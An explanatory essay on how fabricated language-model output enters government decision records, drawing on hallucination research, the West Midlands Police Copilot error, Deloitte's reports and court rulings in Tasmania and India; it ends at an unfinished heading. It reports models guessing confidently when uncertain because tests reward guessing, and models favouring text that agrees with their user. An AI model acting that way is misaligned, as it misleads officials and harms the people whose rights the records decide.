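# Fabricated AI output in government decision records, and who answers for it

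## How a government decision is recorded and where AI text enters it

When a government department decides whether to pay a benefit, grant a licence or release a prisoner, it creates a decision record, which consists of the documents it relied on or produced, including evidence, notes, summaries, advice, reasons and the decision itself. Other officials, lawyers and judges who deal with the case later have usually never met the person concerned and know what happened only from this record.

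Officials now write parts of the record with language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting likely continuations, sometimes drawing on documents. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for these systems, describes their use in hospitals, courtrooms, banks and public-service desks. The models sometimes produce fabricated output, meaning text that states as fact something that does not exist or did not happen. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination". In a decision record, it can cause someone to lose their income, and it is often unclear which of the people who handled the file should answer for it.

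### One file, from claim to appeal

Joan Pettifer, a fictional claimant, is 54 and worked in a school kitchen until her back gave out. She claims a disability payment in a country that reserves it for people who cannot work more than ten hours a week and are unlikely to recover within two years. Her file begins with her evidence: the claim form, a letter from her doctor, a physiotherapist's report and some payslips. The caseworker may ask a language model to read the scanned documents and list them. The model could list a document that does not exist, such as "Report of Dr A. Lindqvist, spinal surgeon, 9 May", and the entry would look just like the others.

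Next the caseworker interviews Pettifer by telephone, and a tool records the call, transcribes it and writes the note. At one point the line crackles for a few seconds. The note reads, "Claimant said she helps at her brother's café three mornings a week." Her brother has no café, and neither she nor the caseworker said anything of the kind.

A model then condenses forty pages to one for whoever takes the case next. Summaries tend to put the events of a person's life in order, so the typical fabrication here would be an event that never happened, such as a return to part-time work in June. An adviser reads the summary and writes advice on whether Pettifer meets the test, using a model to look for clinical guidance and earlier tribunal rulings. Here the model can produce an invented source, such as a guideline with a plausible issuing body and paragraph number, or a ruling with a name, a year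 and a citation.

In most common-law countries, the law requires the department to tell Pettifer the case against her and give her a chance to answer before it refuses her claim, a requirement known as procedural fairness. If the department's letter mentions the café, she can deny it, and the fabrication may well go no further. But the letter may say only that "information on file suggests some capacity for work", which doesn't tell her what to deny.

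The reasons come next. They explain in writing which facts the official found, on what evidence, and how those facts lead to the result under the legal test. Many statutes require reasons, partly because a person who does not know why she lost cannot sensibly appeal. Suppose the caseworker types "refuse, can work part-time" and a model returns two polished pages that include the sentence "I preferred Dr Lindqvist's report to the doctor's letter because it was more recent." The report does not exist, but the sentence would be a fabrication even if it did, because it describes a weighing of evidence that never happened. It is also the hardest of these inventions to check from outside, since no document could confirm or refute it and only the official knows whether the weighing took place.

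A senior official who has the legal power to make the decision signs it. A model may have filled in the cover sheet, including the line "Decision-maker has reviewed all source documents", and that review may not have happened. By signing, the official adopts the findings as their own, regardless of who or what wrote them.

Pettifer appeals, and the department puts together the appeal bundle, the numbered set of documents that both sides and the tribunal will use. A model may write the bundle's index and chronology. It could add a false entry of its own, but it is more likely to repeat false entries already in the record.

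Her first appeal will usually be a merits review, in which a tribunal or a senior official reconsiders the facts and decides the case again. The tribunal can listen to her, ask for the recording and substitute its own decision. In judicial review, a court examines only whether the decision was lawful, and a judge who finds a legal error normally sends the case back instead of awarding the payment. An invented fact is therefore easier to challenge in merits review, although a decision that rests on no real evidence may also be unlawful.

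### How a false sentence loses its origin

The interview note containing the café sentence has a banner saying that software drafted it, and perhaps a link to the recording. The summary repeats the sentence without the banner. The adviser, working from the summary, writes that the claimant "works three mornings a week", leaving out that this is only what she supposedly said. In the reasons, this becomes a finding that she works about twelve hours a week in a family business. By the time of the appeal, the café is on four pages of the bundle, under the names of three officials. All four pages trace back to a single source, a noise on a telephone line, though a reader would naturally take them for four documents in agreement.

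The wording of AI text does not reveal whether a claim is fabricated. A model may hedge a claim that its documents support and flatly assert one that they do not, so its delivery, as Chaturvedi and colleagues put it, "carries no reliable signal of evidential support". Text that looks provisional in a chat window looks as if a person has already checked it once it appears on letterhead with a reference number and a signature, which gives the next reader less reason to check it again. People already tend to accept machine output too readily, which is known as automation bias.

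Someone can catch the error only by going back to the recording, so they have to know it exists and the department must have kept it. Pettifer may not read about the café until months later, and she then has to prove that she does not work there.

### Errors of other kinds

Many false or misleading statements in files are not fabrications. If the summary leaves out the physiotherapist's finding that Pettifer cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, every sentence in it may be true, and she may still lose because of the omission. If the doctor wrote that she can manage light tasks for ten minutes at a time and the summary says ten hours a week, the model has misread a real document. If an irritated caseworker writes that she was "evasive throughout", that is human exaggeration, and there is at least a person to question about it.

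Each kind of error requires a different check. A reader can detect an invented source within minutes by looking it up, but must read the cited source to find a misreading and the whole file to find an omission. Detecting an exaggeration may require asking a witness.

The line between fabrication and misreading is blurry. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on legal uses of language models, call the invented case "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". A citation can lead to a real judgment that does not support the point, comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or is out of date. Here, a made-up quotation from a real judgment counts as a fabrication, but an over-generous reading of a real passage does not. Published figures are seldom broken down this way. Chaturvedi and colleagues' definition of "hallucination" includes any fluent output that the input, the retrieved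 documents or the world fails to support, so it also covers many misreadings.

### The contrast with rule-based automation

Governments were automating decisions long before language models existed, mostly with software that applies fixed rules or formulas to data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by formula, is one example. Such software can do enormous harm. If Pettifer's department had programmed the wrong income threshold, everyone in her position would get the same wrong answer every time. But the error would not produce an invented detail such as the brother's café, and an auditor could find the faulty line for a programmer to correct.

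Language models fail differently from rule-based software. Chaturvedi and colleagues compare a database, which returns nothing when no record matches, with a language model, which returns something even when it lacks the knowledge to answer. They acknowledge that the model can return a refusal, so the contrast is a little overdrawn. A language model's errors arise from the statistics of the whole system, and nobody can locate and patch one the way a programmer fixes a bug. Its behaviour can also change when the vendor updates the model or the department changes the documents it searches, so a tool that passed inspection in March may behave somewhat differently in April. A bad rule leaves a pattern across thousands of files, but fabrications differ from file to file, and an auditor who finds one still has to look for the others.

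### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the fullest account of the causes of fabricated output. The account has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Mix true statements half and half with random false ones, and sort them by treating as true whatever the model rates as probable enough. They prove that

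error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two corrections,

where the corrections are small if false possibilities far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text well. Spelling follows patterns, so a model sorts good spelling from bad with ease and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow none. For each person there is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, and a model that has not met the date often enough cannot tell them apart. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected, at the end of this stage, to fabricate at least a fifth of birthdays. This holds even if the training text contains no errors at all. The facts of Pettifer's life are like birthdays: nothing about the world in general would allow anyone to work out what she does in the mornings.

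In the second stage, developers refine the model, often to reduce such errors. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain, just as students do better on a multiple-choice exam if they answer every question. When Kalai's team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

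*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring perceived reliability, describes a further cause. Developers also train models on human ratings, and the paper points to evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. This can be a problem when a caseworker has told the tool to refuse a claim, because the tool may favor text that agrees with the caseworker.

Researchers disagree about how far fabrication can be eliminated. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a proof that any computable language model must fabricate on some inputs, and conclude that institutions have to govern the problem rather than wait for it to go away. The proof gives limited support for this conclusion because it does not show how many such inputs there are or whether a caseworker would ever type one. Kalai and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that a model that always replied "I don't know"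 would make no errors, and they think developers would move some way in that direction if tests stopped penalising uncertainty.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency directly with a test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health and business. The models answer without tools, so they cannot look anything up, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

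In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

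Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines these percentages as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). They measure how often a model answers anyway when it does not know, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and answered about one in nine of the rest wrongly, or roughly 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones) and the 50% rate together imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, both higher than Carbon's figures.

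The rate depends largely on how developers train a model, which fits the more hopeful view. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But newer models don't always have lower rates. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did, and Carbon more than Argon, although both newer models are more capable overall. A department that accepts an automatic upgrade could therefore get a more capable tool that also guesses more.

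### What supplying the documents changes

Few caseworkers would rely on a model's memory for facts about Pettifer. They give it her file, or use a tool that retrieves relevant passages and writes from them. This helps a good deal, because the model can restate an answer from the text it is given. It does not help when the tool retrieves the wrong passage or the file doesn't contain the answer. If a template has a heading for "current activities" and no document mentions any, the model is still most likely to write an activity under it. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers search-and-retrieval models.

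Taranukhin and Shwartz cite research on commercial legal tools in which retrieval reduced wrong and badly supported answers but did not eliminate them. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failing of all three. Connecting the system to a database of medical literature improved an automatic faithfulness score by 0.013, a statistically reliable but very small gain. All three models are now well behind the best.

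A closer guide to current performance is a benchmark of 120 legal assignments, built with the legal AI company Harvey, in which graders check each piece of work against its source documents. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis reports is 0.03 material "hallucinations" per task, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't know the answer and has nothing to consult. The 0.03 rate may not carry over to benefit claims. If it did, a department that ran one such task on each of 100,000 claims a year would put about 3,000 material errors into its files. One task per claim may be too low an assumption, since Pettifer's claim went through a model at almost every step.

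## Incidents traced by inspectors, regulators and outside readers

The best-documented AI error in a government record is a football match that never took place. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, included it in an October 2025 report on whether supporters of an Israeli club could safely attend a game in the city. The police inspectorate, a committee of MPs and the police conduct watchdog have all looked into how the match got into the report.

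### West Midlands Police and Maccabi Tel Aviv

Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Their match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier had led to violence, and the police expected protests over the war in Gaza. In England, the local council issues a football ground's safety certificate on the advice of a safety advisory group that includes the police and other local bodies. The police can therefore recommend keeping the visiting supporters out, but they don't formally make the decision. Within the force, a gold commander sets the strategy for a match like this, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run a part of it.

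On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom. The answer was a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The manager emailed the results to the silver commander the same day, and the silver commander noted them in the plan for the upcoming match. The manager also presented them at the first gold meeting on 17 September. These dates come from Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs by Craig Guildford, then the chief constable.

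West Ham's opponent on 9 November 2023 was Olympiacos of Greece. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, pointed this out to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He added that Maccabi's last real match in Britain was against Chelsea, and that he had attended it.

In September the force was still planning to let Maccabi's supporters come. Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable who took over as gold commander in October, cited this plan in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) when he denied that anyone had run the search to build a case for a ban, and the dates support him on that point.

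The force's position changed after 1 October, when its head of football policing met by video with the Dutch commanders who had policed the Amsterdam match. Nobody recorded the meeting. The officer took notes by hand, briefed his own commanders orally, typed the notes into an email on 9 October and did not keep the originals.

The ban came before the report that contained the false match. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, set out the sequence in a letter to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026, giving what he called preliminary views. According to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October, and that briefing was not materially inaccurate. The group's chair then asked the force for a clearer rationale. The gold commander of the time replied on 10 October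 with a letter that contained some false statements. On 16 October other officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the false statements. At that meeting the group confirmed its advice that Maccabi should get no tickets, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa later that day.

Public criticism followed at once, including from the Prime Minister. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report that the group would rely on for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander wrote the report, which is dated 23 October and includes the West Ham match. The ban stayed in place, and the game went ahead without Maccabi's supporters.

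The written report therefore cannot have caused the decision of 16 October. The commanders had known of the supposed match since September, and Cooke thought they would have had the report's inaccurate claims in mind when they recommended the ban. But a past match with no reported trouble is a weak reason to keep supporters away, and it is hard to see how this one could have made the difference.

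Other AI output may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also began as a Copilot query. The committee found that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, so the group's chair would have had AI-sourced material six days before the ban. It did not specify which claims came from Copilot. The letter claimed that people "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. Guildford told MPs that the Dutch commanders had said much the same to his officer. Without a recording or original notes, it is now very difficult to separate what the Dutch police said from what Copilot returned.

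### Eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and compared each with the force's records, official Dutch reports and interviews with the Dutch police.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | The force's own records had about 2,000; the Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200 |
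| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The author merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals; there was no significant disorder in the mainly Muslim residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
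| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver; fans also damaged other taxis |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Only the match is plainly a fabrication that inspectors traced to a language model. Several of the other claims exaggerate real events, and the river claim describes a victim as an attacker. People can make all of these errors without software. The figure of 5,000 has two competing human explanations. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a different match, in Paris, while Guildford told MPs that the silver commander had estimated the total over several days as a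 "professional assumption". Lord Mann thought the figure of 500 to 600 fans came from adding about 400 people in a casino to a much smaller group involved in the trouble.

Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits a view one already holds. The pattern of errors supports this, since all of them except the match, which was neutral, made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or put more blame on Maccabi's supporters. The force also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors, but its case to the advisory group concentrated on the danger from the visitors. Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation.

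Cooke also found that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report, and that some of its material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure. As a result, the force relied on some material that nobody had properly validated. This explains how weak claims could get through, but it explains the error about the match less well, because the force's own intelligence manager ran the Copilot search and briefed the results. Sending the report back through the same unit might have caught the error, but only if someone there had looked up the fixture.

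England's national football policing system held no reports on Maccabi. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that the club had played in the country but that nobody had recorded any incidents. One MP, Paul Kohler, asked why the force had not taken that as its answer. Its officers had instead searched the web and used Copilot, which supplied a West Ham match that never happened. The force needed to know how Maccabi's supporters behaved, and if the match had been real, the Metropolitan Police could have described their behaviour in London less than two years earlier. A call to the Metropolitan Police would have exposed the error. When asked why nobody had called, Guildford replied that he believed the item was irrelevant.

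### The denials and the admission

The errors came to light because the report became public. Someone leaked it, and on 23 November the *Sunday Times* questioned its account of Amsterdam after speaking to the Dutch police. The same month, Nick Timothy, an MP who supports Aston Villa, published the whole document (Jewish News, *MP publishes full West Midlands police Maccabi Tel Aviv report*), so anyone could compare it with a fixture list. Guildford nevertheless assured the policing minister, in a letter he signed on 28 November, that the force relied on "robust and credible" intelligence (West Midlands Police, 2025).

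Guildford's account of the false match then changed twice. On 1 December he accepted that the match was an error and told MPs that it came from "social media scraping". When Kohler suggested that the force had done an AI search, he answered, "No, not at all." On 6 January 2026 he told MPs, "We do not use AI", and attributed the error to one officer's Google search. When the committee's chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara, sitting beside him, also denied that the force had used AI.

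Guildford said he learned three days later that the error came from Copilot. He wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct the record and apologise. Another member of the force had meanwhile told Cooke's inspectors the same thing, describing the error as "an AI hallucination".

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. It also found that others in the force knew by 6 January, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which may help explain why he found out so late. The match was treated as ordinary research in the email, at the gold meeting and in the written report. By December Guildford, the chief constable, had ordered a review of the document but could not say correctly where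 the reference to the match came from.

### Who answers for the police report

Several people and bodies were involved between the search and the ban, and each could say another was responsible. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs that "accountability and liability" lay with the advisory group. The committee agreed that the council was ultimately responsible for the decision but found that the police had been its main driver. It criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for a justification afterwards. The group had good grounds to trust a police force on policing, but any member could have read the detailed account of the Amsterdam disorder that Dutch inspectors had published.

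Guildford has since retired. In August 2026, after examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. It saw an indication of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, by a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report, and by a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegation against Guildford is that he may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. These are allegations, and disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow.

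In its announcement, the watchdog said the report of 24 October had "underpinned" the ban. That fits Cooke's order of events only if the watchdog meant the group's second look at the question. The distinction could matter to the officers, because writing a careless justification for a decision already taken is a different failing from causing the decision.

The inspectorate's full report followed in September. It recommended new national guidance on AI in police intelligence work and firm quality checks by chief constables, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The first public correction came more than two weeks after the match, too late to help the supporters who had missed the game.

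### A child protection report in Victoria

A child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT while drafting a non-public report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The child protection service had been told that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The worker's draft described the doll as evidence of the parents' strengths, because they had given the child "age-appropriate toys". The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, published its investigation in September 2024.

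The doll and the allegation about it both existed, so strictly speaking this was a grave misreading of real information, not a fabrication. A search engine would not have revealed the error, because recognising it required knowing what else was in the child's file. To anyone who did not know, the sentence would have seemed harmless, even reassuring.

The worker introduced the text and should have been the first to check it. But the commissioner held the department responsible because it had given staff no specific rules on when or how to use such tools, and its general policies on technology and privacy were far from adequate. The worker had also typed sensitive personal details about the family into ChatGPT, which disclosed them to an overseas company. The department reported the incident to the commissioner in December 2023, after the report had gone to court.

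The commissioner found that the errors had not changed what the department or the court decided about the child. An order required the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for its child protection staff for two years from November 2024. The block addresses new documents but does less about those already on file. When the department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit, it found signs that staff might have used ChatGPT in 100 of them. These signs were mostly stylistic, so they could not establish how many of the documents contained errors or whether ChatGPT had written any particular one.

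### South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026 South Africa's government withdrew its draft national policy on artificial intelligence, which it had just published for public comment. Journalists at the news site News24 had tried to look up the works in its reference list and found that some did not exist.

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, whose department had produced the draft, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. The citations therefore probably entered during drafting, and the department's own quality control should have caught them before publication. Malatsi withdrew the whole document instead of deleting the bad references, and promised consequences for those who had drafted and checked it. This was a stronger correction than most authorities have made, but it was also easier to make at this stage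 because no one had yet been granted or refused anything under the draft policy.

### Deloitte's reports for two governments

The consulting firm Deloitte has had to correct reports for governments in Australia and Canada. The Australian report reviewed the system that automatically penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about A$440,000 for it and published it in July 2025.

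Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside her field. The book did not exist, and neither did several other works in the references. The report, which reviewed an automated welfare system for the government, also included an invented quotation about the unlawfulness of another such system, Robodebt. It attributed the quotation to the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case in which the government conceded in 2019 that a debt it had raised under Robodebt was unlawful.

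Deloitte's team introduced the errors, and both the firm and the department should have caught them before publication. In October 2025, the department issued a corrected version that removed the quotation and added a disclosure that the team had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

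Rudge doubted that this settled the matter. In places the new version replaced a single invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on any particular source. If so, the team had written its conclusion first and found support for it later. The West Midlands report raises a similar worry, and there too the authority first responded that the false item had made no difference. That may be true of one bad citation in a long document, but it is a weaker defence from people who did not know the citation was bad until an outsider told them.

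The Canadian report was a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, and the provincial government paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for it. The plan became public in May 2025. In November, *The Independent*, a local news site, reported that it contained at least four citations to research that did not exist, some of which named real academics as authors. Deloitte replied that it had not used AI to write the plan but had used it "selectively" to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct the citations and stood by the findings. A government relying on the plan would still want to know what Deloitte's staff had read before making the claims those citations were meant to support.

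### The limits of incident collections

No one can work out from these cases how often officials put fabricated output into decision records, because governments do not publish the number of records that officials have drafted or researched with a language model. The Victorian department came closest to producing a figure when it reviewed its files, but it could count only documents that looked as if ChatGPT might have helped. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models fabricate more, that officials use them more, or that more journalists check footnotes.

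The cases are also a skewed sample, because outsiders can look up an invented book but not an invented fact in a private file, such as Joan Pettifer's café. Suppose, for illustration, that models put 100 invented citations and 1,000 invented personal facts into government files in a year, and that outsiders find half of the citations but only one in a hundred of the facts. The public would hear of 50 citations and 10 facts, so invented citations would look five times as common as invented facts when they were really a tenth as common. Whenever invented citations are much easier to detect than invented facts, the known cases will overstate the proportion that are citations. Court cases are skewed in a similar way, because lawyers look up the authorities that their opponents cite.

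Publicity skews the sample further. West Midlands Police came under scrutiny because the Prime Minister had condemned the ban, a newspaper had obtained the report and MPs could summon the chief constable. An invented football match in a report on a minor fixture would probably have remained on file uncorrected. Rudge spotted the false book because he knew the supposed author's work. Someone refused a disability payment has none of these advantages.

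It is often hard to show that a model was the source. Inspectors could attribute the West Ham match to Copilot because a member of the force told them, and Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o only after Rudge had found the errors. Without an admission or a saved copy of the exchange, an invented reference may be a person's mistake, and an official who made something up could blame the software. Collections of incidents can therefore miss AI errors that nobody admits to and include human errors blamed on AI.

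The cases also don't allow a comparison with work done without AI. Police officers misremembered meetings and consultants padded their footnotes before language models existed, and nobody has checked a comparable set of older documents as closely. The cases also involve older models. The Victorian worker used ChatGPT in 2023, and Deloitte's Australian team used a model that has since been surpassed. Newer models may fabricate less often when they can consult documents, but officials also have them write much more of the file.

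## Court rulings on decisions that cited things that do not exist

In 2025 and 2026, courts in four countries ruled on official decisions that cited judgments or studies nobody could find. One decision restricted what a parolee could say. The others concerned company tax and insolvency in India, federal grants in the United States and a disciplinary hearing in South Africa. The complainants won something in every case, but most of the decisions had other serious defects, so it is often unclear how much the fabricated sources affected the outcome.

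### Parole conditions in Tasmania

In 2010 a jury in the Australian state of Tasmania convicted Susan Neill-Fraser of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell. She has always said she is innocent, and all her appeals have failed. She left prison on parole in October 2022, after 13 years, and her parole runs until 2032.

The Parole Board of Tasmania can set conditions for a released prisoner and change them later. In late 2024 Susan Neill-Fraser asked her parole officer whether she could discuss her case, according to Novaknown's *Court Invalidates Susan Neill-Fraser’s Parole Speech Ban Backed by Nonexistent Cases* (2026). In December the board forbade her to tell any media outlet, directly or indirectly, that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. Her lawyers went to the state's Supreme Court the following April. They argued that the condition was improper and breached the freedom of political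 communication implied in Australia's constitution, according to *Legal challenge filed against Tasmanian Parole Board’s decision to gag free speech*, a statement by the Human Rights Law Centre, which acted for her.

In May 2025 the board replaced the condition with a wider one that barred Neill-Fraser from claiming innocence, or disputing her conviction or sentence, through other people, written statements, social media or podcasts. The board said it wanted to protect Chappell's family from further distress. A breach could have sent her back to prison, and under Tasmanian law none of her time on parole would then have counted towards her sentence, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026).

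The board had relied on a "rationale document" in which its secretary, Ben Hancock, listed cases that he said supported the conditions and gave examples of similar conditions elsewhere. According to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), the court heard that the cases did not exist and that AI had invented the examples. This was discovered only because Neill-Fraser's lawyers tried to look up the cases. They told the court in August 2026, and the board withdrew the condition on 25 August. By then she had spent 20 months under one version of the condition or the other.

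On 15 September Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the restrictions invalid because the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness and because the restrictions were uncertain and legally unreasonable. Legal unreasonableness means roughly that no sensible board could have justified them. The state conceded all three points, and also that the board had relied on a document citing authorities that did not exist.

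The fabricated cases are not a separate ground in that list, but they may have contributed to the finding of unreasonableness. The Point reported that Neill-Fraser's lawyer, Patrick Coleridge, told the court the document "argued forcefully" for the condition. The condition's wording would have been a problem even if every case had been real, because a literal reading might have stopped her lawyer from speaking publicly about a new appeal. The constitutional argument is not among the reported grounds either, so the board could perhaps still try a narrower restriction after a fair hearing.

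Guy Barnett, the state's attorney-general, asked the board's chair for an explanation and stressed that the government had no role in the board's decisions. In October the government commissioned the firm KordaMentha to review the board independently. Carolino (2026) reports in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* that the reviewer will examine any inaccurate AI-generated material that reached the board and how the board analyses the information it receives. But the reviewer must not decide whether any individual breached a legal, professional or employment duty. The review may therefore explain how the invented cases reached the board without settling whether Hancock, who supplied them, or the members, who relied on them, should answer for it.

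### A tax assessment in Mumbai

KMG Wires, an Indian company, reported an income of 30.9 million rupees in its tax return for the 2023–24 assessment year. In March 2025 an officer of the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses taxpayers without meeting them, scrutinised the return and raised the company's assessed income to 279.1 million rupees. The demand for tax came in a separate notice.

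The court order in Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) shows that two changes account for the whole difference. The officer disallowed 21.6 million rupees of purchases from a metal supplier, saying the supplier had not answered an official inquiry. But the supplier had replied on 8 March, nearly three weeks before the assessment, with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and other records. The tax office had originally given it one day to respond.

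The other change, worth 226.6 million, concerned loans from the company's directors. Indian law allows the tax office to treat unexplained credits in a company's books as income. The officer applied this to the peak balance of the loans, including money that was already in the accounts when the year began. He cited three judgments in support, none of which exists. KMG's lawyer told the Bombay High Court that real rulings, including some of the court's own, had held the opposite.

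The department admitted that the officer appeared to have overlooked the supplier's reply, and apologised. It admitted that the judgments could not be found, and said that an officer had since issued a correction. But it maintained that the assessment was right on the merits. Its lawyer added that inspectors had visited the supplier's address and found no such business operating there, so the department may have had reason to doubt the purchases.

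On 6 October 2025 the High Court set aside the assessment, the tax demand and a penalty notice because the officer had breached natural justice, the usual Indian term for procedural fairness. He had ignored crucial evidence and had never warned the company about the larger addition or shown how he calculated it. The court said the tax office had to show where it had found the three judgments. The judges wrote that officials who decide people's rights must check AI results before using them.

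The judges sent the case back to the tax office for a new decision. They ordered a fresh notice, time to reply, a personal hearing and a reasoned decision by the end of the year. They also required the office to give at least seven days' notice of any judgment it wanted to rely on. This gives the taxpayer, who has the strongest motive to check the cases, a chance to discover invented ones before the decision. It would be less useful to a taxpayer who has no lawyer and does not know where to look. The judges took no position on how much income KMG really had.

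The Delhi High Court later referred to this ruling in a case about goods and services tax. According to itatonline's summary, *MS J M JAIN PROP SH JEETMAL CHORARIA versus UNION OF INDIA* (2025), the court told the tax departments to verify every judgment before issuing a notice or finalising an assessment, and to take full responsibility for any that came from AI.

### The Indian Supreme Court's stricter rule

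The most severe ruling so far is the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had let the bank begin proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. Singh, a suspended director of Essel, argued that a corporate reorganisation had moved the liability elsewhere. She lost there and again on appeal to a higher tribunal.

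Her lawyer told the Supreme Court that the precedents in the tribunal's decision were fake. The judges checked all six and found that three did not exist. The other three were real judgments, one of them cited under the wrong name, but the tribunal had attributed paragraphs to them that they do not contain. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed these false attributions.

The bank told the court that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal reviewing the decision had repeated the list in its own judgment. Earlier in the year, the same two Supreme Court judges had heard a property dispute that also involved fake judgments. Those had got past both a trial court and a high court, according to Supreme Today's *When AI Fakes Fooled a Court*. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing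 “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reports that the judges said then that a court's reliance on such material might amount to misconduct and not just legal error.

In *Singh*, on 2 July 2026, the judges went further. They declared that a decision that relies on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the precedents bore on the outcome directly or indirectly, and that a court must set it aside "even if an iota" of such material enters the process. They cancelled both tribunals' decisions and sent the bank's application back to be decided, preferably within two weeks. They expressed no view on who should win.

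### Grant conditions in Washington

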